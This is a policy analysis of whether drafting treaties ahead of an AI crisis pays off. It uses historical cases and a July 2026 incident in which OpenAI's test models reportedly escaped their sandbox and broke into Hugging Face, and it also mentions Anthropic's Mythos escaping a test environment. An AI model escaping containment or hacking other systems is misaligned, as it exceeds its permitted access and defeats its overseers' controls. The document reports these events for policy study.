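The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents as Chernobyl. The IAEA was more experienced by then, but governments adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on reactor safety, and in 2015 the other governments settled for a declaration instead. An able institution and a written proposal were not enough to produce new binding rules, though governments may have had less reason to write new treaties because the ones from 1986 already existed.

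The ozone treaty took longer to prepare. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Industry resisted controls for years, but the UN Environment Programme opened negotiations in 1981, and governments had already adopted a framework convention when scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. The convention required research and cooperation but no cuts. The Montreal Protocol added cuts in 1987, along with restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out and a procedure for tightening the limits later.

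Preparation had clearly advanced the diplomacy. The politics also changed, as DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits and Secretary of State George Shultz helped bring a US administration that disliked regulation behind a strong treaty. But substitutes were not yet ready. In 1986 DuPont said it could bring them to market in about five years if regulation created the demand.

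The ozone hole may have mattered less to the Montreal Protocol than people think. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the talks did not take it into account because scientists had not yet established its cause. Public alarm may still have influenced the governments that sent the negotiators. But if the hole did matter less, Montreal is an example of patient diplomacy more than of a crisis that made a prepared agreement possible.

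The Three Mile Island accident led to no treaty. Very little radiation escaped, and none of it harmed another country. Foreign governments sent observers and revised their own emergency plans, but they saw the accident as an American failure that American regulators could fix.

Three Mile Island did lead US nuclear companies to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. The institute's inspectors visited plants, compared their performance and used pressure from other operators to improve the worst ones. After Chernobyl, operators around the world used the institute as the model for a similar association. This partly answers Leicht's worry that a minor shock could use up the best chance for action, since such a shock may instead leave behind a working institution for other countries to copy.

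### The draft that waited seven years

Wilkinson and colleagues also offer the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as a model for AI. HFCs replaced many of the gases that damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase them down. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, a US-led amendment had been ready for years, which allowed a quicker agreement once governments were willing.

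The small island states of Micronesia and Mauritius, along with Morocco, made the first proposal in 2009, according to the environmental institute IGSD (2016). The US, Canada and Mexico supplemented it that September with the text in UNEP's *Draft decisions and proposed amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (2009). Their draft was almost complete. It listed the gases, banned trade in them with non-members, and cut their use to 15% of a baseline by 2033 in richer countries and by 2043 in developing ones. Square brackets marked many of the dates and percentages as open to negotiation. The three countries hoped the amendment would take effect at the start of 2011.

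Instead, governments discussed it year after year. Support grew quickly at first. *Recent International Developments Under the Montreal Protocol* reports that 41 countries signed a declaration on HFCs in 2009, 91 in 2010 and 108 in 2011. But the protocol had 197 members, and some of the largest developing countries were not ready. In April 2015, according to the Shakti Foundation, India first showed that it was willing to accept a phase-down. The African countries joined the supporters that year. IISD's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016) describes four rival proposals by the summer of 2016 and a last session that nearly collapsed before delegates agreed just before 7 a.m. on a Saturday.

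So drafting did not hold up the agreement. Finishing the text a year earlier would have achieved nothing, and there was no sudden crisis in which negotiators could have used it. They also had advantages that the US and China would lack in AI talks, including a respected parent treaty, a fund to help poorer countries comply and almost 30 years of practice.

The draft seems to have lasted well. The Kigali amendment puts its limits in a new Article 2J and its list of gases in a new Annex F, as the 2009 text did. Most richer countries must reach the same 15% that the draft proposed, but three years later. The structure survived while the dates and baselines changed, which suggests a low δ for treaty text. The seven years of meetings may also have been useful, because governments had a specific proposal to object to and could see which changes would satisfy one another. An organisation that wants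 the same benefit has to get officials arguing about its draft before the crisis.

### What the cases prove

These cases make it plausible that preparation can save months, but they can't be used to estimate s1 − s0, partly because of how they were chosen. The study behind the five conditions used shocks that were well documented and often mentioned in debates about AI. Wilkinson and colleagues picked three crises with different kinds of response. Famous crises tend to be the ones with dramatic results, and in both studies the conditions for success were worked out after it was known which cases had succeeded.

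Prepared cases may also have been easier from the start. Governments build institutions and write drafts where they already have interests in common. Suppose half of all crises are easy and half are hard, and preparation raises the chance of an agreement from 50% to 55% in easy crises and from 5% to 10% in hard ones. Suppose also that governments prepared for 80% of the easy crises but only 20% of the hard ones. Agreements would then follow 46% of the prepared crises and 14% of the unprepared ones. A historian who compared the two groups would credit preparation with adding 32 points, more than six times its real effect of five points.

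Foreign ministries and research institutes also hold drafts for crises that never came, or that passed without anyone opening the file. Historians rarely write about this kind of preparation, and if ten groups prepare and one succeeds, they will study the group that succeeded.

The attacks of September 11, 2001, allow a slightly better comparison, because two UN texts on terrorism were already available. The General Assembly had adopted a convention against financing terrorism in 1999, but only four countries had ratified it when the attacks happened. Enough others then joined for it to take effect in April 2002. India had proposed the other text, a comprehensive convention on terrorism, in 1996. Governments still haven't adopted it, largely because they can't agree on who counts as a terrorist. The crisis and the forum were the same for both texts, but the one that succeeded was narrower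 and had already been through its hardest negotiations. A treaty to pause the largest training runs looks more like India's draft.

A fair study would start from a complete list of shocks in some field, such as every serious nuclear or chemical accident since 1950, whatever happened afterwards. Researchers who did not know the outcomes would score how prepared governments were beforehand and how hard agreement looked. The study would then compare crises of similar difficulty. Ideally, some differences in preparation would have arisen by chance, for example because a budget cut ended one drafting project but not another. The study would also need a list of preparations for crises that did not happen, to estimate how much effort goes unused.

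### Measured returns to preparation

Researchers have estimated the returns to some kinds of disaster preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared US disaster spending with later damage and estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. In 2019, the National Institute of Building Sciences used engineering models to estimate that federal grants for reducing disaster damage returned about $6 for each dollar spent.

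These ratios can't substitute for s1 − s0 because they also include the chance that a disaster happens and the size of the damage. The same ratio can therefore reflect many different effects. A $1 million flood barrier returns $15 for each dollar if it has a 10% chance of preventing $150 million of damage, or a 1% chance of preventing $1.5 billion. Like the vaccine factories, a barrier also works without a rival's consent.

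Healy and Malhotra's other result may apply better to AI. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. This gives politicians a reason to spend too little on preparation, which leaves good projects unfunded. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI. Everyone benefits when companies and governments can coordinate in a crisis, but whoever builds that ability pays for it alone, and a company that commits to a plan also gives up some freedom to act. If little preparation exists, the first useful work may add more than later work would.

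Evidence on speed is closer to what the organisation needs. A 2015 study for UNICEF and the World Food Programme found that measures such as storing supplies and training staff in Chad, Madagascar and Pakistan saved about two dollars for each dollar spent and made the response more than a week faster on average. Saving a week is useful when people need food, but preparation for a treaty would have to save months, and even then the treaty can fail for other reasons.

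COVID-19 was a test of preparation that depended more on politics. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries on their preparedness, with the US first and the UK second. Both then had many deaths from COVID-19, and early comparisons found little sign that better-prepared countries had done well. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) later adjusted for countries' age structures and for deaths missing from official records, and found that better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths. Since the adjustment reversed the apparent result, lessons drawn from a few unadjusted treaty cases may also be misleading. The US result is also a warning that a country can have excellent plans and leaders who don't follow them.

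### When preparation helps the wrong side

After September 11, a group of American officials used a policy window for a plan that had little to do with the attacks. The Project for the New American Century, a think tank, had argued since 1997 for removing Saddam Hussein from power in Iraq. In 1998 Congress passed a law that made his removal official policy, though it did not order an invasion. George W. Bush campaigned in 2000 on a "humble" foreign policy. Before the attacks, his advisers disagreed about Iraq. Some wanted to use American power to remove hostile governments, while Colin Powell's State Department was cautious and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, was more concerned with Russia and China.

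There was no evidence that Iraq had helped carry out the attacks. But the attacks made officials afraid of something worse, especially terrorists with biological or nuclear weapons, and Iraq had once run chemical and biological weapons programmes. The people who already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein could now present their plan as an answer to that fear. Their allies in senior posts included Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. The US invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of the weapons it had cited to justify the war.

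This case is encouraging evidence that a ready plan can be powerful, because the public had not been demanding an invasion and the plan did not need to fit the event closely. An accident with an AI trading program might similarly give influence to people who worry about AI takeover, but it might just as easily help people who want a national project to build superintelligence before China does. If the second group has a plan and allies in office, s0 is lower than it would otherwise be. The organisation's work could then be worth more, because there is a bad outcome to prevent, or worth nothing, because the other side has already won over the officials who decide.

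A badly executed response can also damage the cause behind it. Hillary Clinton's support for the Iraq War hurt her in the 2008 Democratic primaries and helped Barack Obama, who had opposed the war. If governments rushed through an AI pause that was easy to evade and costly to honest companies, voters might turn against the next proposal.

Good preparation for the same war went largely unused. In 2002 the State Department began the Future of Iraq Project, which brought more than 200 Iraqi exiles and other experts into 17 working groups on subjects such as justice, water and the economy. In their reports, the groups warned of disorder after the government fell and of the danger of leaving soldiers without work. The Pentagon, which controlled the occupation, made little use of the reports. In May 2003 the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving hundreds of thousands of trained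 soldiers without jobs. The reports were more a collection of advice than a plan a general could carry out, so using them would have taken effort. Still, the clearest difference between the plan to invade and the plans for afterwards was how much influence the planners had with the people in charge.

Other harms are less dramatic. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their emergency plans, so that each knows how the others intend to respond. Mengesha cites experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which uncertainty about the threshold for a catastrophe made groups much less likely to cooperate to avoid it. Knowing one another's plans might reduce a related kind of uncertainty between governments. But Mengesha also lists ways the registry could fail. Participants might treat a filed plan as proof that they were ready,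 or describe responses that they had no ability or intention to carry out. Companies could influence the choice of scenarios so that the list left out the threats that would cost them most.

A draft treaty carries a similar risk. Officials who know that one exists may feel less need to negotiate now, and opponents who read it have years to prepare their objections. Keeping the draft secret avoids the second problem but prevents the kind of discussion that made the HFC amendment acceptable.

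### A defensible range

The historical cases can't give s1 − s0 directly, so the organisation can estimate it from three questions. This table applies them to a draft US–China pause on the largest training runs, written in one year by a small group. Each answer assumes that a usable crisis occurs and that the answer to every question above it is yes.

| Question | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
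| Would a prepared text be ready in time when one written from scratch would not? | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Would both governments sign something close to it? | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Would a suitable text be missing without this organisation's work? | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.4% | 6.8% |

The first row comes from the illustrative window lengths in the previous section. The second is low because the agreement would be harder to accept than any of the successful treaties here. The Chernobyl conventions left countries free to run their reactors as before, and the ozone treaties restricted products for which companies could develop substitutes. India's terrorism draft and the long wait for the HFC amendment show that a text can sit unused even when many governments want one. The third row accounts for competing drafts. Researchers at MIRI have already published a draft agreement to prevent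 the creation of superintelligence, and governments have their own treaty lawyers who could write one.

The best guess of 1.4 points leaves out effects in both directions. Early discussion of a draft might make governments more willing to sign, but the draft might also be misused or give officials false confidence. Nobody has measured these effects. It seems reasonable to round down to about one point, because the Future of Iraq Project had far more staff and better access than the organisation will have, and decision-makers still ignored it. The lowest and highest estimates in the table require all three answers to be extreme at once, so a more plausible range is zero to four points, with some chance that the effect is negative.

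That is well below the five points in the original example. With the same invented figures for the reporting rule, the break-even probability rises from 8% to 40% if preparation adds only one point, and to 10% if it adds four. Preparing for an easier agreement would not obviously be better. If the governments had a 50% chance of signing a pact to share information about AI accidents, preparation would add 4.5 points by the same method, but the pact might be worth only a fifth as much as a pause.

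The estimate also covers only one small group's draft, not preparation in general. If nobody else were writing a usable text, the third question would not apply, and the best guess for what having one adds would be 4.5 points. Governments that carried out the whole Chatham House list might achieve more than that, since working inspection tools could change whether rivals are willing to sign, but they would also spend far more than the organisation's budget.

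Experiments could narrow the range by measuring how quickly groups agree on a text, rather than whether the final agreement is good. Suppose researchers ran crisis simulations with former officials and gave a prepared draft to half the groups at random. A few dozen simulations could show whether the draft halved the time groups took to agree on a text. To detect a rise from 30% to 35% in the share of groups that reached a good agreement, with the usual 80% chance of noticing a real effect, researchers would need almost 1,400 simulations with the draft and as many without it.

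The other two rows need different evidence. Former negotiators could mark the clauses in the draft that Washington or Beijing would refuse, and forecasters could estimate the chance of signature with and without those clauses. Historians could compare more treaties with the drafts that came before them, as with the 1984 nuclear guidelines, and ask the negotiators which texts they had in front of them. The third row is the easiest to check. Before writing anything, the organisation can spend a week finding out how many similar drafts exist and whether any official who would take part in the talks has read one.

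## Testing the estimates on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models had done it. On August 26, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

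The organisation can use this incident to check its estimates. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a serious breach with limited immediate consequences. The damage was far below the thresholds in the forecasts of harmful events, but the breach alarmed people who make decisions about AI, so it meets the definition of a warning shot. Whether it was also a usable crisis depends on what governments did next.

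### The political response

| Date (2026) | Response | Connection to the incident |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter from AI company employees | Commentators link the two, but the letter had other causes |
| August 3 | Letters to OpenAI from a House subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general | Direct |
| September | Calls from the heads of AI companies to slow down | Came later, with at least one other cause |
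| September 9 and 18 | California's audit laws and executive order | The governor cited recent incidents |
| September 21–23 | Statements at the UN | Direct in some cases |
| October 4 | US task force | Came later, connection unclear |
| November 30 | Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | Came later, connection unclear |
| December 4 | Report that the European Commission plans investigations | Direct |

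More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" by July 29, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* connects the letter to the incident, arguing that the attack demonstrated the risks the signatories feared. But the signatories were mainly worried about companies automating AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists the incident as the latest of several alarming disclosures since April, and notes that Anthropic had called on June 4 for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The incident probably strengthened a campaign that was already under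 way.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The incident may have influenced them, but *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits a researcher's resignation with drawing attention to AI safety that month.

The connection is clearest at the UN. Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that on September 21 a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the hack. On the same day, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems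 without permission, though they did not name the incident. Two days later Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council.

The leaders asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Neither the US nor China signed, which The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) gives as a reason to doubt that global rules will follow. In his speech on September 22, President Trump said that the US "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

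Less than two weeks later, Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported in October. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact in a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would commit countries to human oversight of AI, independent checks and disclosure of incidents, and Britain will promote it in 2027, when it is president of the G20. Burnham said he was worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. Both announcements came months after the incident, and either might have happened without it.

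The European Commission's plans are more firmly linked to the incident. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Anthropic found its cases when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement.

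By early December, no binding international agreement had resulted and Congress had passed no law in response, but California had passed two laws on independent audits of AI systems, neither of which limits what a company may build. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on September 9, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes him citing "recent incidents". One law sets criteria for choosing organisations to verify AI systems. The other requires the state to set up a register of auditors by January 1, 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

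OpenAI came closer to voluntary restraint. It paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Tan's model of the race would not have predicted even this partial pause. But OpenAI was repairing its own security, and by mid-November it was releasing flagship models again, starting with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Whether the crisis was usable

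The incident fit some of the MIRI researchers' conditions for a useful warning shot well and others poorly. It was *timely*, because people could still switch off every system involved. It was also *sudden*, at least for the public, who learned of the break-in and of OpenAI's responsibility for it less than a week apart. OpenAI's staff had seen some of the behaviour in late May, but the company did not disclose this until late August.

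The incident was *visceral* mainly for insiders. Altman told reporters it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", but no hospital closed and no OpenAI customer lost service. Voters who did not follow technology news could easily have missed it.

Whether the incident was *unexpected* depends on the audience. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about it was new. In the previous nine months, officials had largely ignored four similar events: the hacking campaign that relied on Anthropic's coding agent, the breach of the Mexican agencies, the escape of Anthropic's Mythos model from a test environment, and the discovery of what a security firm believed was the first fully automated ransomware attacker. The July incident may have got officials' attention partly because the companies said publicly that it was important, whereas Anthropic had disclosed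 the Mythos escape deep in a 244-page document.

*Attribution* went unusually well. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, reports that many experts first suspected a foreign government. Their mistake lasted only five days because OpenAI traced the attack to its own models and admitted it. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would not have confessed, so Leicht's worry about late attribution still applies to deliberate attacks.

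There was a *backlash* against AI development, but it was divided. Fifteen Republican attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, and Alabama's later subpoenaed the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI asked California to strengthen a safety law that the company had lobbied against in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who suspects that stricter rules would also help OpenAI by holding back its competitors.

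Other companies used the same attention to defend AI models that anyone can download. On July 24, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter urging the US government not to ban such models. By the following Monday, dozens of companies had formed an alliance to build them for cyber defence (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). They could cite the incident itself in support, because Hugging Face had studied the attack with a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. American models had refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigation from an attack.

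Overall, the incident looks like a partial crisis. It helped to produce audit rules in one state, and it gave European regulators a reason to use powers they already had. An agreement to share information about AI accidents might have been possible, since several governments and the companies were asking for better disclosure. The organisation could not have used the crisis to advance its draft for a US–China pause on the largest training runs. The US government publicly rejected international control, and there is no sign that the incident brought Washington and Beijing any closer to talks about a pause.

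### Whether a larger shock is still to come

In late July, Axios wrote that the momentum for slowing AI had reached a historic tipping point. People who agree can point out that the heads of rival AI companies asked for limits on their own industry, which would have seemed very unlikely a year earlier. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, called the speeches at the UN an inspiring groundswell but wanted governments to follow them with licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous work.

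Others in AI policy expect at least one bigger shock. One of them compared the summer of 2026 with the crash of 1929, the attack on Pearl Harbor and the launch of Sputnik, and concluded that the real window had not opened. For it to open, in this view, governments would at least have to treat AI as a danger on the scale of the Soviet Union and spend accordingly. That is a high bar, since binding treaties followed Chernobyl and the ozone hole without mobilisation on that scale. A better reason to think the window was small is that the one government able to regulate most of the leading developers did not want a treaty.

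A larger crisis of the same kind could be more visceral than the July incident and still be no more useful for bringing about a pause. Perrigo reports that downloadable models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI expects many outside models to match them soon. Criminals could then start a wave of thefts and shutdowns that millions of people would notice. But the obvious response would be to restrict downloadable models, especially Chinese ones, and treat the attacks as a security problem.

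Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, disagrees with both sides and argues that talk of AI going rogue is self-serving hype that leads regulators to the wrong fixes. If Klonick is right, the incident drew a lot of attention to the wrong problem, and more of it would not have helped.

### Traces of preparation

The most direct evidence that anyone had prepared is a memo written for an event in early 2026. It compared the coming moment to February 2020, just before COVID-19 took over politics, and warned that AI policy could become the most important issue in the world almost overnight. It argued that policymakers would then have no time to think, so organisations should do their thinking beforehand.

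The memo recommends that each organisation choose the one to three crises it considers most likely, write a detailed checklist of specific tasks for each, and update it at least twice a year. The organisation should then work backwards to what it would wish it had already done. For example, an organisation whose first task is to call the staff of a congressional committee would find out whether it knows any of them. The author also saw a risk that acting on a false alarm could damage the credibility of other groups, but expected the fear of looking foolish to make most people act too late rather than too early. The author admitted to not having finished a checklist either.

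The author published the memo after the incident and reported in a note at the top that some people had found planning inspired by it very helpful in their response. This is encouraging but weak evidence. It is second-hand, it leaves out what those people did and whether any official acted differently as a result, and people who found their checklists useless had less reason to write to the author. It also concerns speed and organisation, which are only part of what determines whether governments reach a good agreement.

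A better-documented example comes from California, where Newsom told state agencies in an executive order of September 18 to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of an emergency "kill switch" for AI. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the idea came from a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes AI agents defeating companies' security protocols as the background to the governor's recent actions. As Kingdon would have expected, the vetoed proposal was still available two years later, when the same governor had a reason to want it.

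Legislators had also introduced the bills for both audit laws before the incident, in early 2025. The state's legislative session ended on August 31, 2026, so the bills might have passed that summer anyway. The incident gave Newsom an argument for signing them, but it is impossible to tell how much it raised the chance that he would.

Europe had prepared more thoroughly. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the incident had to be reported under the AI Act, though future ones may not have to be. The Commission's new enforcement powers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, so it could question the companies without waiting for a new law. By mid-October it had reportedly done so. Some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing, so Europe's preparation may turn out not to have covered this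 incident.

American law had the same kind of gap. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien point out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents involving models they use only internally. California, Illinois and New York had reporting laws, but the incident probably fell below their thresholds. The public learned about it because two companies chose to disclose it. If the organisation had written its modest reporting rule a year earlier, it might well have made the same mistake and required reports only for accidents that hurt someone or caused serious damage.

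An emergency channel between AI companies, like the ones Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, might also have shortened the five days between the two companies' announcements. When Hugging Face reported the attack to the police as the work of an unknown outsider, the company that could identify the attacker had not yet made the connection.

Governments already had several proposals for an international agreement. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) had asked them to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026, and MIRI's researchers had published a full draft treaty. The leaders who met in September borrowed at most the general idea that states should meet when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, and they did not open negotiations. Governments adopted two conventions within five months of Chernobyl,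 but almost five months after OpenAI's announcement they had no common text to negotiate over. A better draft would probably not have changed this, because the main obstacle was that the US government did not want a treaty.

"Pacing the Frontier" shows how many people in the industry think preparation is still missing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praises the signatories for requesting only the groundwork for a later intervention. They used a warning shot to ask for crisis preparation, which suggests they also expect a more serious incident.

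### Revising the estimates

The organisation should first update its estimate of the share of alarming AI events that are usable. Suppose it had thought that one in ten would be usable for a US–China pause, and was about as confident as if it had already watched ten such events. The incident is an eleventh and counts as a failure for this purpose, so the share falls to one in eleven, or 9%. For an easier goal, such as sharing information about accidents, the organisation might count the incident as half a success, which would raise the share from the same one in ten to 1.5 in eleven, or about 14%. When p is small, it changes roughly in proportion to the share, so an initial p of 10% would become about 9% for the pause and 14% for the easier agreement.

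The incident also shows that an event can reach the UN Security Council without killing anyone or costing a billion dollars. Forecasts of deaths and damage leave such events out, so an organisation that relied on them alone should raise p a little. But if it counts the July incident as a possible window, it also has to count the four similar events that officials ignored. Adding those as failures lowers the usable share for a pause to one in fifteen, or about 7%. For a pause, the larger number of alarming events and the smaller chance that each one matters push p in opposite directions, so leaving it about where it was seems reasonable.

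The evidence on the length of the window is more hopeful, because the debate continued well past the 72 hours that some advisers consider decisive. Fortune (2026) discussed whether OpenAI's announcement would lead to regulation the day after it was made, and the industry's letter on downloadable models came out within those 72 hours. But OpenAI's technical report revived the debate in late August, as did the UN meetings in September, and the Commission was still preparing to act in December, 136 days after the announcement.

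The earlier example gave a 50% chance of a 3-month window, 30% of a 9-month window and 20% of a 24-month window. This window lasted longer than three months, if the later responses belong to it. If we again count the old estimate as ten cases, and split the new case three to two between the 9-month and 24-month windows, the chances become 45%, 33% and 22%. This raises the first row of the estimate for s1 − s0, which depends on the 9-month window, from 30% to 33%.

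The second row was a 15% chance that both governments would sign something close to the draft. Trump's speech is a reason to lower it, perhaps to 12%, but not much further, because his term ends in January 2029, about two years before the deadline in the example, and a worse accident could change his mind before then. The case gives no reason to change the third row, the 30% chance that a suitable text would be missing without the organisation's work. The product falls from 1.4 points to 1.2, which still rounds to one point, so the break-even probability stays at 40%.

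For the agreement on accident information, the same change to the first row raises the marginal effect of preparation from 4.5 points to about 5. The case also suggests an easy way to improve any draft of such an agreement, by covering unreleased models and incidents in which nobody gets hurt.

These revisions are small because the organisation can't learn from a single case which of its features mattered. OpenAI confessed, which a foreign government or a criminal would not do. The victim was another AI company that understood the attack. By then, Anthropic was already calling for a pause mechanism and the US government had restricted some of Anthropic's models. An organisation with less confidence in its starting estimate should revise it by more. If it had given its one-in-ten share only as much weight as two past cases, the July failure alone would cut that share to about 7%.

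The outcome isn't final either. If the Commission fines a company, or the G20 adopts a compact with inspections, the incident will look more usable than it did in December. The organisation should write down now which of these results it expects and by when, so that it can't decide afterwards that the outcome was inevitable.

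## Estimating what the same effort would achieve through immediate policy

The break-even formula uses two figures for immediate policy: r, how much a year of lobbying raises the chance that a rule passes, and b, the value of the rule. So far the organisation has used placeholders of 2 percentage points for r and a fifth of the value of a US–China pause for b. The figure for b looks much too high for a rule that only makes companies report accidents.

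### How often policy changes

Congress completes so few of the measures its members introduce that lobbying can look hopeless. In the 2023–24 Congress, members introduced 19,315 measures and 275 were completed, or 1.4%, according to LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*. The rate for the Congress before that was 2.0%. The current Congress has been slower still, with 79 of 14,273 measures enacted after 14 and a half months, according to TribLive.

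These rates understate the chances of a bill that somebody is seriously trying to pass. Members introduce many bills to make a point, and several bills may compete to settle one issue. Others become law inside larger packages. University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* quotes a finding that this happened to hundreds of bills in 2023–24. If the number were 400, counting them would raise the success rate from 1.4% to 3.5%. Passing a bill can also be much easier in a state than in Congress. California's legislature usually sends the governor around a thousand bills a year, and Governor Newsom has signed more than four in five.

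A better base rate comes from issues that people were lobbying on. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials in Washington between 1999 and 2002. They asked each lobbyist in a random sample to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes, and the researchers followed each one for four years.

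Policy did not change on almost seven issues in ten in the first two years, and after four years it still had not changed on six in ten. Of the issues with no change after two years, only about one in seven changed in the next two. When policy did change, the change over four years was large more than twice as often as it was modest. A commentator at the Progressive Policy Institute calls the 40% of issues on which policy changed within four years an astonishing success rate, given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington.

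But the 40% figure measures how often policy changed, which is weak evidence of what any one group's lobbying achieved. According to the publisher's summary at Chicago Reference, resources explain under 5% of success. One reason is that a well-funded campaign tends to attract well-funded opponents. Their efforts can cancel out, even though either side would lose ground if it stopped. Baumgartner and colleagues found that it helped more to be defending the existing policy or to have allies in government, especially the president. An organisation that wants a new federal AI law therefore starts from the weaker position, and should look for a sponsor in office before seeking more money.

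### Sharing the credit for a law

Every group that worked for a successful law can claim credit for it, and these claims often add up to more than the total credit available. Suppose three groups lobby for a bill that needs all their support. The bill would fail if any one of them dropped out, so each can truthfully claim full credit. Now suppose the bill needs only two of the three. It would still pass if any one group dropped out, so by the same test none of them made a difference, even though the bill would fail if all three dropped out.

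The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, avoids both results. To calculate it, we list every order in which the groups could join and, for each order, give all the credit to the group whose arrival gets the bill passed. We then average each group's credit over all the orders, which gives each group a third in both cases.

That is a fair way to share credit, and it stops three funders from each counting the same law in full. But to decide whether to join, the organisation needs to know how much joining would raise the chance of passage, given what it expects everyone else to do. If four capable groups already meet the committee's staff every week, a fifth may add almost nothing, however much credit it would get afterwards. The allowance for competing drafts in the draft treaty estimate applied the same standard.

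Baumgartner and colleagues counted an average of 23 major players per issue, about 40% of them government officials. As a rough check, dividing a 30% chance of change in two years by 23 gives 1.3 percentage points each, not far from the original guess of 2. The division is crude because some of those players were opponents and some changes would have happened anyway. A better method is to estimate how much the supporters' combined work raises the chance of passage, and then what share a newcomer would add.

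### What the AI laws require

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because a threshold based on size could miss smaller but dangerous models. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) notes that the threshold would have been out of date within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the underlying model's final training run.

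A duty of care would have given companies a financial reason to hold back a model they knew to be dangerous. It would have done less about dangers they did not recognise, or about models it did not cover.

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who work on those risks if they raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar but gives companies 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident.

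Winter and Bullock observe that these laws essentially require documents that the leading companies were already publishing voluntarily. A company can comply with both laws and still build something dangerous, as long as it describes its safeguards honestly. The laws could prevent harm if an outsider spots a bad plan, or if a company behaves better because it has to explain itself. New York's law adds little to California's because it covers mostly the same companies.

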